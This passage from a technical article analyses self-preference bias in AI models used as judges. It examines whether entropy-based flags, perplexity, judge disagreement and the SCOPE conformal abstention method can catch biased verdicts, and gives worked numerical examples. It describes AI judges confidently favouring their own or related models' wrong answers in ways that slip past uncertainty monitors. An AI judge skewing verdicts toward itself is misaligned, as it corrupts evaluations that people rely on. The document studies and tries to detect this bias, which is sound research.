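| 4 | 0.88 | 0.53 | Own |

As the extra credit b that a judge gives its own answer increases, entropy first rises, because the credit offsets the other answer's higher quality, and then falls once the judge starts to prefer its own answer. A judge with b = 4 has the same entropy as an unbiased judge but reaches the opposite verdict. The linear correlation between b and entropy over the whole range would be zero, even though b completely determines the entropy.

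A detector would look only at self-favouring verdicts, the last two rows of the table. In those rows, stronger favouritism means lower entropy, but entropy can still separate harmful verdicts from legitimate ones. With b = 2, a judge prefers its own answer with probability 0.73 if that answer is worse by 1 and 0.95 if it is better by 1, so the entropies are 0.84 and 0.28 bits. Flagging verdicts with entropy above 0.5 bits would catch the harmful verdict and accept the legitimate one. If b rises to 4, the harmful verdict also has a probability of 0.95 and an entropy of 0.28 bits, so the same threshold would miss it.

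In this model, an uncertainty flag would work best against mild favouritism and fail to detect the most severe cases. Real judges are more complicated, partly because they may misjudge the quality of both answers.

### Confident grading within a model family

The proposal would face a serious problem if judges were confident when showing favouritism, and *An Empirical Analysis of Uncertainty in Large Language Model Evaluations* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible example. Six general-purpose models graded Llama2-7B's answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions on a scale from 0 to 9. The study used the probability of the rating token as the judge's confidence.

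Llama2-70B, a larger model from the same family, gave an average rating of 7.875 with a confidence of 0.953. Xie and colleagues compare these figures with averages of 6.456 and 0.654, but those averages include Llama2-70B. The other five judges averaged a rating of 6.17 and a confidence of 0.594, which makes the gap larger. On a second set of 170 instructions, Llama2-70B's confidence was 0.960, compared with 0.590 for the others.

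Xie and colleagues suspect that the larger model overrates the smaller model's answers because similar training data and writing styles make those answers familiar to it. If so, a judge favours a related model's answers with high confidence, and flagging uncertain verdicts would miss this bias.

The experiment can't separate this explanation from general overconfidence. Llama2-7B wrote every answer in the test, so Llama2-70B might have been just as confident when grading answers from an unrelated model. To find out, the researchers would have needed to test it on such answers under the same prompt, and to test judges from other families on answers from models in their own families.

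Llama3-70B, from the next generation of the family, is the closest thing to a second related judge. It gave Llama2-7B the second-highest average rating, 7.250, but its confidence was 0.644 on MT-Bench and 0.548 on the second set. A family connection evidently doesn't guarantee high confidence, though the two generations may have less in common than two Llama 2 models do.

Llama2-70B was also unusually confident when both answers came from its own model family. In a pairwise test on MT-Bench between Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B, its confidence was 0.908, compared with an average of 0.775 for the other five judges. It remained the most confident judge when Xie and colleagues asked for stated confidence or measured agreement across repeated runs, so the result doesn't depend on token probabilities. A preference for its own family over another can't explain this confidence, though familiarity with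 both answers could have raised it.

The paper also includes answers from outside the Llama family, in 220 comparisons about the 2024 Olympics that the researchers built to test their own judge, ConfiLM. When Llama2-70B's confidence was at least 0.8, its verdicts were right 57.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% to 72.1% for the other five general-purpose judges. With so few comparisons, differences of a few points mean little. Still, Llama2-70B was clearly overconfident about answers from outside its family, so I think general overconfidence is the simpler explanation for its 0.953. All the judges reasoned before these verdicts and had average confidences close to 1, so the experiment doesn't show whether Llama2-70B is more confident about answers from its own family.

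On the 170 instructions, reasoning before rating lowered Llama2-70B's average rating of Llama2-7B from 7.924 to 6.965, while the other judges' averages changed by between −0.41 and +0.15. Xie and colleagues interpret such a drop as weaker favouritism. If that interpretation is right, bias fell even though Llama2-70B's confidence rose slightly, from 0.960 to 0.966. But the final token is a poor measure of a reasoning judge's uncertainty, and there are no oracle labels to show whether 7.924 was too high. Roytburg and colleagues, who used a control, found that reasoning raised excess self-preference for some judges and lowered it for others.

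Xie and colleagues themselves leave the relationship between uncertainty and bias to future work.

### Familiar text as a possible cause

Familiarity is measurable. A model's perplexity on a text shows how surprising it finds each token on average, given the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gives the n tokens of the text. The perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5, and 10 if every token has a probability of 0.1. Perplexity measures how predictable an answer is to the judge, while verdict entropy measures how uncertain the judge is about which answer is better. Both answers can have low perplexity even when the verdict entropy is high.

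Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour their own answers because they favour text with low perplexity. They used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared answers from two models. For each pair of answers, they computed the difference in the judge's perplexity. They grouped the pairs by this difference and compared how often the judge and the human raters preferred the first answer.

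Four of the six open models tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For most of the judges, results were similar whether or not a pair contained the judge's own answer, so an answer's perplexity mattered more than whether the judge had written it. All six models also had lower average perplexity on their own answers than on other models' answers. These findings could explain how a judge favours its own work without recognising it.

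The explanation doesn't fit every judge. One of the four, oasst-pythia-12b, favoured low-perplexity text and found its own answers more predictable than others', yet it had a slightly negative self-preference bias. GPT-4 had the strongest bias of the eight models in the study's first experiment. It agreed with people in 94.5% of cases when they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% when they preferred the other one. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't test the explanation on GPT-4 because they couldn't obtain its perplexities. They added several Llama models, which also responded to perplexity more than people did, but the collection contains no human ratings of those models' own answers.

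The analysis also doesn't hold length or quality constant. Long, formulaic answers may have low perplexity because much of their text is easy to predict, and a judge may prefer them for their length or structure.

Pombal and colleagues tested the idea with their criteria-based judges. They measured self-preference as a ratio, which is above 1 if a judge wrongly passes its own answers more often than other models'. They sorted the answers into four groups by the judge's perplexity and recomputed the ratio within each group. If low perplexity fully explained self-preference, the ratio should be about 1 in each group, since the answers in it have similar perplexity.

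For nine open-weight judges, the ratio in the lowest-perplexity group was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench (programming problems), 1.03 on medical conversations and 0.94 on IFEval (following precise instructions). The last figure is statistically indistinguishable from 1. Pombal and colleagues conclude that familiarity can't account for self-preference. That is reasonable for the programming result, but very little self-preference remained on the other two tasks. The groups are also broad, so a judge's own answers may still have been more predictable than the others in the same group. The higher-perplexity groups contain too few of the judges' own answers to give a reliable result.

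The programming results differed more clearly by whether the judge recognised its own answer. The ratio was 1.88 when it did and 0.72 when it did not. The corresponding ratios were 1.01 and 0.78 on medical conversations, and 1.16 and 1.09 on IFEval. These figures combine different judges, so part of the difference could arise because judges that often recognise their own text are also more biased in general.

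The ratio also varied with answer length. On LiveCodeBench, it was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own answers and 5.32 for the longest quarter. Pombal and colleagues suggest that longer answers are harder to evaluate, which would again make it hard to tell favouritism from difficulty.

Familiarity and self-recognition could each make a judge confidently favour its own answer, because either could add a large b to that answer. Neither study measured verdict entropy, so this link remains a hypothesis. Wataoka and colleagues suggest giving a judge's verdict less weight when the judge's perplexity on the text is low, although they didn't test this. Because low perplexity means the text is familiar to the judge, this could reduce the weight of confident verdicts that an entropy flag would miss.

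### Difficulty and disagreement as warning signs

A flag based on uncertainty assumes that favouritism is concentrated in cases the judge finds difficult. Pombal and colleagues provide an indirect test of this on LiveCodeBench. They grouped programs by how accurately all 12 of their judges had assessed them, so the programs that most judges got wrong count as the hardest. They then computed the self-preference ratio at each level of difficulty. The table shows four of these levels for the four models that wrote the best programs:

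| Judge | All programs | 50–60% accuracy | 60–70% | 70–80% | 80–90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 13.74 | 14.66 | 7.36 | 0.00 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 | 1.13 | 1.98 | 3.98 | 7.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.86 | 1.33 | 2.06 | 2.76 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 2.28 |

GPT-5's overall ratio is so high because it wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs failed, but only about 2% of those that unrelated models' programs failed. Its self-preference was strongest on the harder programs and disappeared on the easiest ones in the table. The self-preference of GPT-oss-120B, an open model also from OpenAI, did not change consistently with difficulty. Its ratio rose from 1.13 to 7.35 across the table as the programs became easier. Outside the table, it was 8.36 on 29 harder programs, which the judges assessed with 40–50% accuracy, and zero on the programs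 they assessed with more than 90% accuracy. A flag that selects difficult cases might therefore catch much of GPT-5's self-preference, but it would miss GPT-oss-120B's on the easier programs in the table.

The estimates are imprecise, especially for easy programs, where good models make few mistakes. The 95% interval for GPT-oss-120B's ratio of 7.35 runs from 1.34 to 21.10. A program's difficulty for 12 judges is also only a proxy for one judge's uncertainty, since a judge may be confident about a program that most others misjudge.

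Pombal and colleagues come closer to a working way to flag self-preference, using agreement between judges. When they discarded the IFEval criteria on which their 12 judges often disagreed, the judges' average self-preference fell. This suggests that some form of uncertainty can help find biased verdicts. But the method requires running several judges, and disagreement between them may have little to do with how unsure any one of them was.

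Judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that every model's answer had failed, so any "pass" was an error. They measured agreement among the largest judges from five model families with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench, so the judges tended to pass the same failures. Flagging only the cases where judges disagree would miss many of these errors.

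### What a direct test requires

A direct test would take one judge's self-favouring verdicts and use AUROC to measure how well entropy separates the harmful ones from the legitimate ones, as determined by oracle labels. A high AUROC would show that entropy detects mistakes, but those mistakes might have nothing to do with authorship.

The same calculation is therefore needed for comparisons between the reference response and other models' answers. Suppose entropy has an AUROC of 0.72 when the judge picks its own answer and 0.71 when it picks another model's. The flag would still help remove bad verdicts, but it would be detecting errors in general rather than self-preference. An AUROC of 0.80 for the judge's own answers and 0.60 for the others would be better evidence that entropy detects something specific to self-preference, if the two sets of questions were equally difficult.

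Another approach tests whether the excess over the matched control is larger for uncertain verdicts than for confident ones. But when a self-favouring verdict has low entropy, it is because the judge gave its own answer a high probability, and that probability is also the first term in the excess. Confident verdicts will therefore tend to have a larger excess even if the differences between the judge's own answers and the controls are pure noise.

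To avoid this, an evaluator can measure uncertainty and excess on different comparisons. If a question has several matched controls, the judge's entropy on one of them can measure its uncertainty about the question, and the others can supply the baseline for the excess. This would test whether favouritism is stronger on questions where the judge is uncertain. The comparison of AUROCs is still needed to test whether the entropy of the self-favouring verdict itself reveals the bias.

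Roytburg and colleagues have most of what is needed to test single verdicts, including oracle labels, probabilities for each verdict and, for many questions, several controls. Their published analysis compares averages, but their code and data are public, so other researchers could run this test.

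## Setting a rule that flags suspect verdicts

A flag is a rule that accepts a new verdict or marks it as suspect. The measurements so far suggest three candidates: high entropy, disagreement between the two answer orders, and a rise in the judge's probability when its own answer replaces another model's.

| Rule | Needed for each new verdict | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| High entropy | Token probabilities, 2 calls | A labelled sample, to set the threshold |
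| Order disagreement | Text only, 2 calls | None |
| Rise over the matched control | Token probabilities, 2 calls plus 2 per control | An oracle label for every question |

### Comparing the three rules

An entropy rule flags every verdict whose entropy is above a chosen threshold. The threshold is hard to choose because a judge's probabilities rarely match its accuracy. Badshah and colleagues tested a simple method for keeping errors below 10%, which was to accept every verdict with a probability above 0.90. On MT-Bench, this accepted 90.7% of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts, and 25.1% of those were wrong. It kept errors below 10% in only one of 12 combinations of judge and benchmark.

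The order rule flags a comparison if the judge picks a different answer after the two answers swap positions. It needs neither token probabilities nor a threshold, so it works with any commercial judge. But when a judge outputs only a letter, this rule is a coarser version of the entropy rule. If the judge gives its own answer a probability above 0.5 in one order and below 0.5 in the other, the average lies between 0.25 and 0.75, so its entropy is at least 0.81 bits. Any entropy threshold below 0.81 bits flags every comparison that the order rule flags. It also flags comparisons where the judge leans slightly towards the same answer both times, such as with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6.

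In the tests by Badshah and colleagues, entropy separated right from wrong verdicts better than order disagreement in all 12 combinations. For Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, the AUROC was 0.777 for entropy and 0.679 for order disagreement. On the harder JudgeBench, order disagreement was slightly better for Qwen2.5-7B (0.589 against 0.583), but neither was much better than chance. Both rules flag close calls, so neither will flag a judge that confidently picks its own answer in both orders when the other answer is better.

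The matched control is the only one of the three that targets favouritism, but the test by Roytburg and colleagues depends on oracle labels. An evaluator has no such label for a new question, and one who did would already know whether the verdict was wrong. The control doesn't work without the label, because a judge that gives its own answer 0.9 against the reference response and another model's answer 0.5 may simply have written the better answer. The control can therefore detect a judge's favouritism on a test set, but it can't by itself flag a new verdict.

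The diagnosis can still show where flags are most needed. On programming tasks, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own worse answers an average probability of 25.8%, among the lowest of the 11 judges, but its excess over the control was the highest, at 10.3 points. Llama-3.3-70B had a large excess on MMLU but none on MATH500 (−3.8 points), so its self-favouring verdicts need more scrutiny on factual questions than on mathematics.

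Even with labels, researchers normally estimate favouritism for a group of verdicts, not for a single one. For Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500, the excess averaged 20 points, but the reported p-value implies a standard deviation between questions of about the same size. If the values follow a bell curve, about one question in six shows no excess, although the judge is clearly biased overall.

Other measures of self-preference also don't identify which individual scores favouritism raised. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, before any control for quality, Claude Opus 4.7 scored its own selections 0.51 points higher than other models' selections, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored its own 0.52 points higher. The gap was highly significant for Claude (p < 0.001) but could easily be chance for DeepSeek (p = 0.35).

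### What a flag catches

An invented example shows how a flag can be useful for finding errors but nearly useless for finding favouritism. A judge gives 1,000 self-favouring verdicts, and an entropy rule flags 225 of them:

| Type of verdict | Total | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 120 | 680 |
| Wrong guess | 150 | 90 | 60 |
| Wrong through favouritism | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| All | 1,000 | 225 | 775 |

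Precision and recall measure how well the rule works. Precision is the share of flagged verdicts that have the fault in question, and recall is the share of verdicts with that fault that the rule flags. For errors of any kind, precision is 105 out of 225, or 47%, and recall is 105 out of 200, or 53%. Across all verdicts, 20% are wrong, so a flagged verdict is more than twice as likely as average to be wrong.

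Only 15 of the 225 flagged verdicts are cases of favouritism, a precision of 7%. The flag misses 35 of the 50 cases, so its recall is 30%. Flagging 225 verdicts at random would catch about 11.

If the evaluator drops the flagged verdicts, the error rate falls from 20% to about 12%, but the share of errors caused by favouritism rises from 25% to 37%. This makes the remaining errors more harmful in a ranking, because favouritism always helps the judge's own answers, while mistakes from guessing go in both directions and partly cancel out.

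A real evaluator could not fill in the whole table. Oracle labels would show that 200 verdicts are wrong and that the flag caught 105 of them. If, on the same set of questions, the judge picked its own worse answer 200 times and the matched control only 150 times, the evaluator could estimate that favouritism added about 50 errors, but could not identify which ones.

### How SCOPE sets the threshold

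SCOPE, which Badshah and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, uses labelled comparisons to choose an entropy threshold. The evaluator first sets α, the highest acceptable share of errors among accepted verdicts, for example 10%. The procedure then has five steps:

1. Collect a calibration set of comparisons in which humans have chosen the better answer, leaving out ties.
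2. Run the judge on each comparison in both orders, and record its verdict and its Bidirectional Preference Entropy, the entropy of the averaged probability.
3. For each possible threshold, count the verdicts at or below it and the errors among them.
4. Choose the highest threshold that satisfies the condition below.
5. Accept a new verdict if its entropy is at or below that threshold, and abstain otherwise.

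The condition is:

errors − α × accepted verdicts ≤ −1

With α at 10%, there may be at most 9 errors in 100 accepted verdicts, or 49 in 500. A threshold that accepts fewer than 10 verdicts cannot qualify. The −1 is a safety margin for the next comparison, which can add at most 0.9 to the left side.

In this invented calibration set, the rule allows three of four thresholds:

| Threshold (bits) | Accepted | Errors | Errors − 0.1 × accepted | Allowed |
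|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 12 | −8 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 300 | 28 | −2 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 350 | 36 | +1 | No |
| 0.9 | 420 | 41 | −1 | Yes |

SCOPE would choose 0.9, although 0.8 fails, because the 70 verdicts between the two thresholds happen to include only five errors.

Badshah and colleagues state that the error rate among accepted new verdicts will then be at most α, averaged over random draws of the calibration set and the new comparison. This guarantee assumes that the calibration and new comparisons are exchangeable, meaning that swapping a new comparison with any calibration comparison wouldn't change the probabilities. Sampling them all at random from a single pool satisfies this assumption. The guarantee holds even with a poor judge, but SCOPE then accepts fewer verdicts, or none if no threshold qualifies.

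### SCOPE's reported error and coverage

Badshah and colleagues took 2,000 comparisons from each benchmark, used half for calibration and half for testing, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. With a limit of 10%, the average error among accepted verdicts was between 9.7% and 9.9% in every combination. Without abstention, the judges were wrong in 12.0% to 26.9% of cases. Coverage, the share of verdicts that SCOPE accepted, varied much more:

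| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% | 89.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% | 98.3% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3% | 93.5% | 58.3% |

SCOPE accepts far fewer verdicts under a stricter limit. At 5%, Llama-3.1-70B's coverage on MT-Bench fell from 54.3% to 7.2%. Coverage was also very low on JudgeBench, the benchmark most like the tasks researchers use to measure harmful self-preference. Even with the limit at 10%, SCOPE accepted only 2.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts and 11.4% of Qwen2.5-14B's on that benchmark.

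Badshah and colleagues report that SCOPE accepts up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as a simpler rule that chooses a threshold without the safety margin. The simpler rule also measured uncertainty using the probability from a single order. Since the safety margin can only make a threshold stricter, the extra coverage must come from SCOPE's better uncertainty measure.

A few hundred calibration labels were enough. For Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench, coverage was 36.0% with 50 labels, 49.9% with 200 and 54.8% with 1,000. Wrong labels reduced coverage much more than having few labels did. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 5% of the calibration labels at random, the same judge's coverage fell to 14.7%, and with 10% flipped it fell to 2.2%. The error rate stayed below the limit, but partly because SCOPE often accepted no verdicts, and the averages appear to count those cases as zero error.

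Wrong labels make it hard to calibrate with labels from other models. Chen, Wang and colleagues used a panel of three models that disagreed with human annotators on 26% of pairs. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, even a perfect judge will seem wrong 20% of the time, and a 10% limit on errors becomes almost impossible to meet.

The evaluator also has to set the threshold using the same kind of comparisons they will apply it to. When Badshah and colleagues calibrated on RewardBench, where the judges did best, and tested on MT-Bench or Chatbot Arena, the error rate rose to between 14.9% and 20.3%. When they calibrated on either of those and tested on RewardBench, the error rate was only 3.5% to 6.7%, which means SCOPE was rejecting more verdicts than necessary.

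### How firm the guarantee is

The proof of SCOPE's guarantee has a gap. It assumes that, at the chosen threshold, the judge will do as well on average on a new comparison as on the calibration comparisons. But SCOPE selected that threshold because the judge did well on the calibration comparisons there, without using the new comparison.

A counterexample is a judge that is wrong in 12% of its verdicts, whatever their entropy. The verdicts accepted at any threshold then have a true error rate of 12%, but in about two thirds of calibration sets of 1,000, at least one threshold would satisfy the condition by luck. Whenever SCOPE accepted verdicts from this judge, 12% of them would be wrong on average, even though the limit is 10% and exchangeability holds perfectly.

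The gap arises because SCOPE's loss is not monotonic. Conformal risk control, the statistical method on which SCOPE builds, gives an exact guarantee when a stricter rule can never increase the loss. The error rate among accepted verdicts can go either way as the rule becomes stricter. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, analyses a similar rule without the safety margin and proves a bound with an extra term:

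error rate ≤ α + 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1)

Here n is the size of the calibration set, and K measures how unstable the threshold is. K is the largest number of places the threshold moves up or down the confidence ranking when any one comparison is removed from the data. With α at 10%, an average K of 5 adds 0.9 percentage points to the bound with 1,000 calibration comparisons and 8.9 points with 100. K tends to be small when the confidence ranking separates errors from correct verdicts well.

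*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also finds that the excess shrinks as the calibration set grows but can't in general be eliminated without further assumptions. In SCOPE's tests the average error stayed within the limit, probably because entropy separated wrong verdicts from right ones reasonably well. It may do so less well among self-favouring verdicts, because the judge is confident in some of the wrong ones.

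The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible calibration sets, while an evaluator usually has just one. Badshah and colleagues ran SCOPE on MT-Bench with Skywork-Critic, an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for judging. The error averaged 9.8% across splits, but with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so it probably exceeded 10% in nearly half of the splits.

*Trust or Escalate* (2024) offers a stronger guarantee, in which the evaluator also chooses what chance to accept that the calibration set is misleading. It uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, a cautious upper limit on the true error rate, calculated from the errors in a sample. If a single fixed threshold accepts 300 calibration verdicts and the error rate limit is 10%, a 95% Clopper-Pearson bound allows about 21 errors, while SCOPE allows 29.

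This caution reduces coverage. On MT-Bench, Badshah and colleagues found coverage of 17% to 23% for *Trust or Escalate*, compared with 25% to 54% for SCOPE. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they gave *Trust or Escalate* a confidence measure with only three possible values, which largely limited it to accepting unanimous verdicts. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) also uses the Clopper-Pearson bound and reports error rates at or below the target in every configuration. It reaches higher coverage than abstention alone by sending uncertain cases to a second mode of evaluation.

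Some guarantees cover a different error rate. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) counts an abstention as zero loss and limits the average loss over all comparisons. Under a 10% limit, a rule could accept the judge's verdicts on 200 of 1,000 comparisons even if 90 of those verdicts were wrong. The average loss would be 9%, but 45% of the accepted verdicts would be wrong.

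### Errors hidden among self-comparisons

Even an exact guarantee would apply only to the accepted verdicts as a whole. In another invented example, SCOPE accepts 2,000 verdicts, of which 200 are self-comparisons, meaning that one of the two answers is the judge's own:

| Accepted verdicts | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-comparisons | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Other comparisons | 1,800 | 135 | 7.5% |
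| All | 2,000 | 195 | 9.75% |

The overall error rate meets the 10% limit, although nearly a third of the verdicts on self-comparisons are wrong. In a ranking based on the accepted verdicts, the judge's own position would be much less reliable than the others. The overall error rate would exceed the limit if self-comparisons rose from 10% to just over 11% of accepted verdicts, and it would reach almost 19% if they made up half.

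Badshah and colleagues mention self-preference as one reason to need a method like SCOPE. They don't report a separate error rate for self-comparisons, so their results can't show whether SCOPE controls this bias.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that abstaining on uncertain cases can improve average accuracy while widening the accuracy gap between groups. Abstention could still work well when a model was already equally accurate on every group, but a biased judge is unlikely to be. If the judge is confident when it favours its own outputs, a stricter threshold will mostly remove errors from other comparisons.

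A single threshold can also fail when the mix of groups changes. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on multiple-choice questions. With one threshold for all questions, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups changed. The study didn't test judges, but adding more of a judge's own answers to a benchmark changes the mix in the same way.

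### Separate thresholds for self-comparisons

One remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for the comparisons most at risk. Evaluators must identify this group without labels, which is easy because they know who wrote each answer and which one the judge picked. The group should contain only self-favouring verdicts, rather than all self-comparisons. Suppose a rule accepts 100 self-comparisons. The judge picks its own answer in 40 of them and is wrong in 8 of those 40. It is wrong in only one of the other 60. The error rate is 9% for all 100 comparisons but 20% for the self-favouring verdicts.

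The evaluator also has to decide whether to group answers from other models in the judge's family with the judge's own answers. *Who Judges Matters* measures favouritism at the level of the model family, because its judges never score their own answers. If a judge does favour other models in its family, verdicts in their favour also need a stricter threshold.

Salem and colleagues organise groups as a tree, from all questions down to particular subjects and levels of difficulty, and give each group its own threshold. Each extra group raises the chance that at least one calibration is misleading by luck, so they divide the permitted risk of a misleading calibration by the number of groups (the Bonferroni correction). They leave out any group with fewer than 30 labelled examples.

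For self-preference, even two groups would need a fair number of labels. If the total risk of a misleading calibration is 5%, each group gets 2.5%. Under the Clopper-Pearson bound, certifying that at most 10% of a group's accepted verdicts are wrong takes at least 36 accepted verdicts with no errors, or about 150 if 5% of them are wrong. If the threshold accepts only half of the self-favouring verdicts, the evaluator must label about 300 of them to get those 150. Searching for the best threshold can raise these numbers further.

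These labels must cover the judge's own answers, so labels for comparisons between other models can't replace them. A different judge needs a new set, and an updated version of the same judge probably does too. People need to label only one set per judge and type of task, rather than every new verdict, but this work still makes a method meant to avoid human labels less appealing.

Separate thresholds also reduce coverage. In Salem and colleagues' tests, coverage for the two best-performing models was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold, but neither model had any violations in 500 trials on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. On the harder MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B still exceeded the limit slightly, and the other model abstained on every question.

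Their design includes a fallback that would be risky for self-preference. If an answer fails the threshold for its own group, the method tries the threshold for the broader group, which may be more lenient. A self-favouring verdict could therefore be accepted after failing the stricter threshold. An evaluator should disable the fallback for these verdicts.

A separate threshold can work only if entropy differs between harmful and legitimate verdicts within the group. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-72B compared its answers with GPT-4o's on MMLU, only 45% of its self-favouring verdicts were correct. Out of 100 such verdicts, a rule that kept all 45 correct ones could keep at most 5 of the 55 harmful ones if no more than 10% of the verdicts it kept were to be harmful. A less precise rule would also have to reject many correct verdicts, and if the judge were as confident in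 its harmful verdicts as in its legitimate ones, the rule would have to flag every self-favouring verdict.

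## What to do with a flagged verdict

After flagging a verdict, an evaluator can discard it, ask the judge again in another form, ask a different judge or a person, or change the judge. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on all verdicts rather than only uncertain ones, so their results may not apply to flagged verdicts, which are closer calls than average. No remedy can correct a confident biased verdict that the flag missed.

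| Remedy | Extra work per flagged comparison | What triggered it in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Drop it or call it a tie | None | Uncertainty, order disagreement |
| Ask again with reasoning | 2 longer calls | Nothing, all verdicts |
| Split the judgment into dimensions | 2 longer calls | Nothing, all verdicts of biased judges |
| Disguise authorship | 2 rewrites and 2 calls | Nothing, all verdicts |
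| Use other judges | 2 calls per judge | Nothing, all verdicts |
| Ask a person | Several minutes of reading | Not tested as a remedy |
| Fine-tune or steer the judge | Training, then 2 calls | Nothing, all verdicts |

### Dropping the verdict or calling it a tie

Methods such as SCOPE, which accepts a verdict only if its entropy is low enough, show that dropping uncertain verdicts can reduce the overall error rate. This doesn't mean that it reduces self-preference. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with the reference responses on 100 questions. It confidently picks its own answer in 40 cases and the reference in 25. In the other 35 it is unsure, and it picks its own answer 20 times and the reference 15 times. Its self-win rate, the share of comparisons that its own answers win, depends on what the evaluator does with the unsure verdicts:

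| Treatment of the unsure verdicts | Own wins | Reference wins | Self-win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them all | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Drop them all | 40 | 25 | 61.5% |
| Count each as half a win for both | 57.5 | 42.5 | 57.5% |
| Drop only the self-favouring ones | 40 | 40 | 50% |

Dropping the unsure verdicts raises the self-win rate from 60% to 62%, because the judge picks its own answer more often when it is confident (40 of 65, or 62%) than when it is unsure (20 of 35, or 57%). This moves the rate further from the truth if the judge's answers deserved to win only half the comparisons, but closer if they deserved to win 65%. You can't tell from the self-win rate alone which happened.

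Counting the unsure verdicts as ties keeps all 100 questions in the result and pulls the self-win rate towards 50%, regardless of the answers' quality. Chen, Wei and colleagues similarly record a tie when a judge picks different winners in the two answer orders. Ties are the safer choice when the two models are close in quality, but they understate the difference when one model is better.

The correction in the last row of the table would lower any judge's self-win rate, biased or not, so its result does not show that it is the best correction. For example, a fair judge might confidently pick each side 35 times and guess in the other 30 comparisons, choosing each side 15 times. Its self-win rate is 50%. Dropping only its 15 unsure self-favouring verdicts leaves 35 wins out of 85, or 41%, which biases the result against the judge's own answers. An evaluator who drops verdicts should therefore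 apply the same threshold to verdicts for and against the judge. A stricter threshold for self-favouring verdicts can limit errors among the accepted ones, but it also lowers the win rate of a fair judge.

Dropping unsure verdicts can also change the mix of opponents. Suppose a judge's answers win 90 of 100 comparisons with a weak model and 50 of 100 with a model as good as the judge, for an overall win rate of 70%. The evaluator drops 10 unsure verdicts from the first set, 6 of them wins, and 60 from the second, 30 of them wins. The overall win rate rises to 80% (104 of 130), mainly because most of the comparisons with the equal opponent are gone. Averaging the win rates against each opponent instead gives 71.7%, which removes most of this distortion.

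### Asking again with more reasoning

A judge that gave its first verdict as a single letter can reconsider the comparison step by step. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested this with five judges on the same mathematics, knowledge and programming tasks on which they measured harmful self-preference. In one setting, the judge reasoned briefly before its verdict. In another, they used reasoning models that DeepSeek had built by further training Llama and Qwen models on the outputs of its R1 model, and these reasoned at much greater length. The table gives the harmful self-preference propensity, the rate at which a judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one, averaged over the five judges:

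| Task | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50.2% | 29.3% | 21.7% |
| MMLU | 65.9% | 54.1% | 48.8% |
| MBPP+ | 52.2% | 32.0% | 11.1% |

The propensity fell at each step for every judge on every task. Qwen2.5-7B's propensity on MATH500 fell from 56.9% to 19.3% with brief reasoning, while Llama-3.3-70B's on MMLU fell only from 73.4% to 68.5%. Chen, Wei and colleagues suggest that a judge's reasoning helps more on tasks that require more reasoning.

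The last column is harder to interpret than the middle one. The long-reasoning judges are different models, and they graded their own answers, which contain different mistakes than the original models' answers. The drop from brief to long reasoning may therefore come partly from a change in the questions and answers. The brief-reasoning results don't have this problem, because the same model judged the same answers in both settings.

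Roytburg and colleagues repeated the brief-reasoning test with a matched control. They describe the results as inconsistent and say that Qwen models seem to favour themselves more when they reason. The table below shows selected results, with the figure without reasoning first in each cell and the figure with reasoning second. All figures except the number of cases are percentages or percentage points. The control column is again the judge's own figure minus the excess.

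| Judge and task | Own worse answer | Matched control | Excess | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, MATH500 | 35.7 → 45.9 | 38.5 → 27.5 | −2.8 → 18.4 | 28 → 122 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.7 → 46.6 | 40.3 → 27.7 | 9.4 → 18.9 | 29 → 148 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MATH500 | 49.1 → 46.6 | 36.7 → 38.3 | 12.4 → 8.3 | 24 → 102 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 52.8 → 48.1 | 42.5 → 52.9 | 10.3 → −4.8 | 111 → 852 |
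| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4 → 68.2 | 42.1 → 58.5 | 23.3 → 9.7 | 58 → 591 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MBPP+ | 38.7 → 26.8 | 29.7 → 22.7 | 9.0 → 4.1 | 63 → 196 |

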